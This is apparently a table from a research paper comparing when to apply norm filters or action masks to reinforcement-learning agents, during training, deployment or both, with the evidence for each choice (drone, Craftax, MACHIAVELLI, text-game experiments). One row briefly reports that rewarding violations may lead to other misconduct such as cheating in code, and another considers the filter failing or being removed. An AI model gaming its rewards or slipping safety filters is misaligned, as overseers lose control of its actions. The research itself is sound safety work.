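| A reliable filter is available throughout, and the rules stay the same | Both, with the same filter | Proof for a perfect filter; experiments with drones and simulated driving |
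| Training is in a simulator that matches deployment, and no filter will be available later | Training only, with penalties | Experiment in Craftax |
| Exact rules are available only in the simulator | Both, with exact masks first and a learned predictor later | Experiment for invalid actions; argument for norms |
| The norm model is too slow to run on every turn | Both, through a generator trained before learning starts | Experiment in text games |
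| The agent is already trained, and retraining costs too much | Deployment only | Experiment in MACHIAVELLI, with a large loss of points |
| The norms change often | Deployment only, with an editable filter and broad training in a simulator | Argument |
| The filter may fail or someone may remove it | Both, with a penalty for corrections in training | Experiment with drones and spacecraft; the penalty helped little in Snake |
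| The norm model misses many violations | Both, with a different norm model at deployment | Argument |
| Rewarded violations may lead to other misconduct | Training only or both | Experiment for cheating in code, with mixed results; argument for everyday norms |
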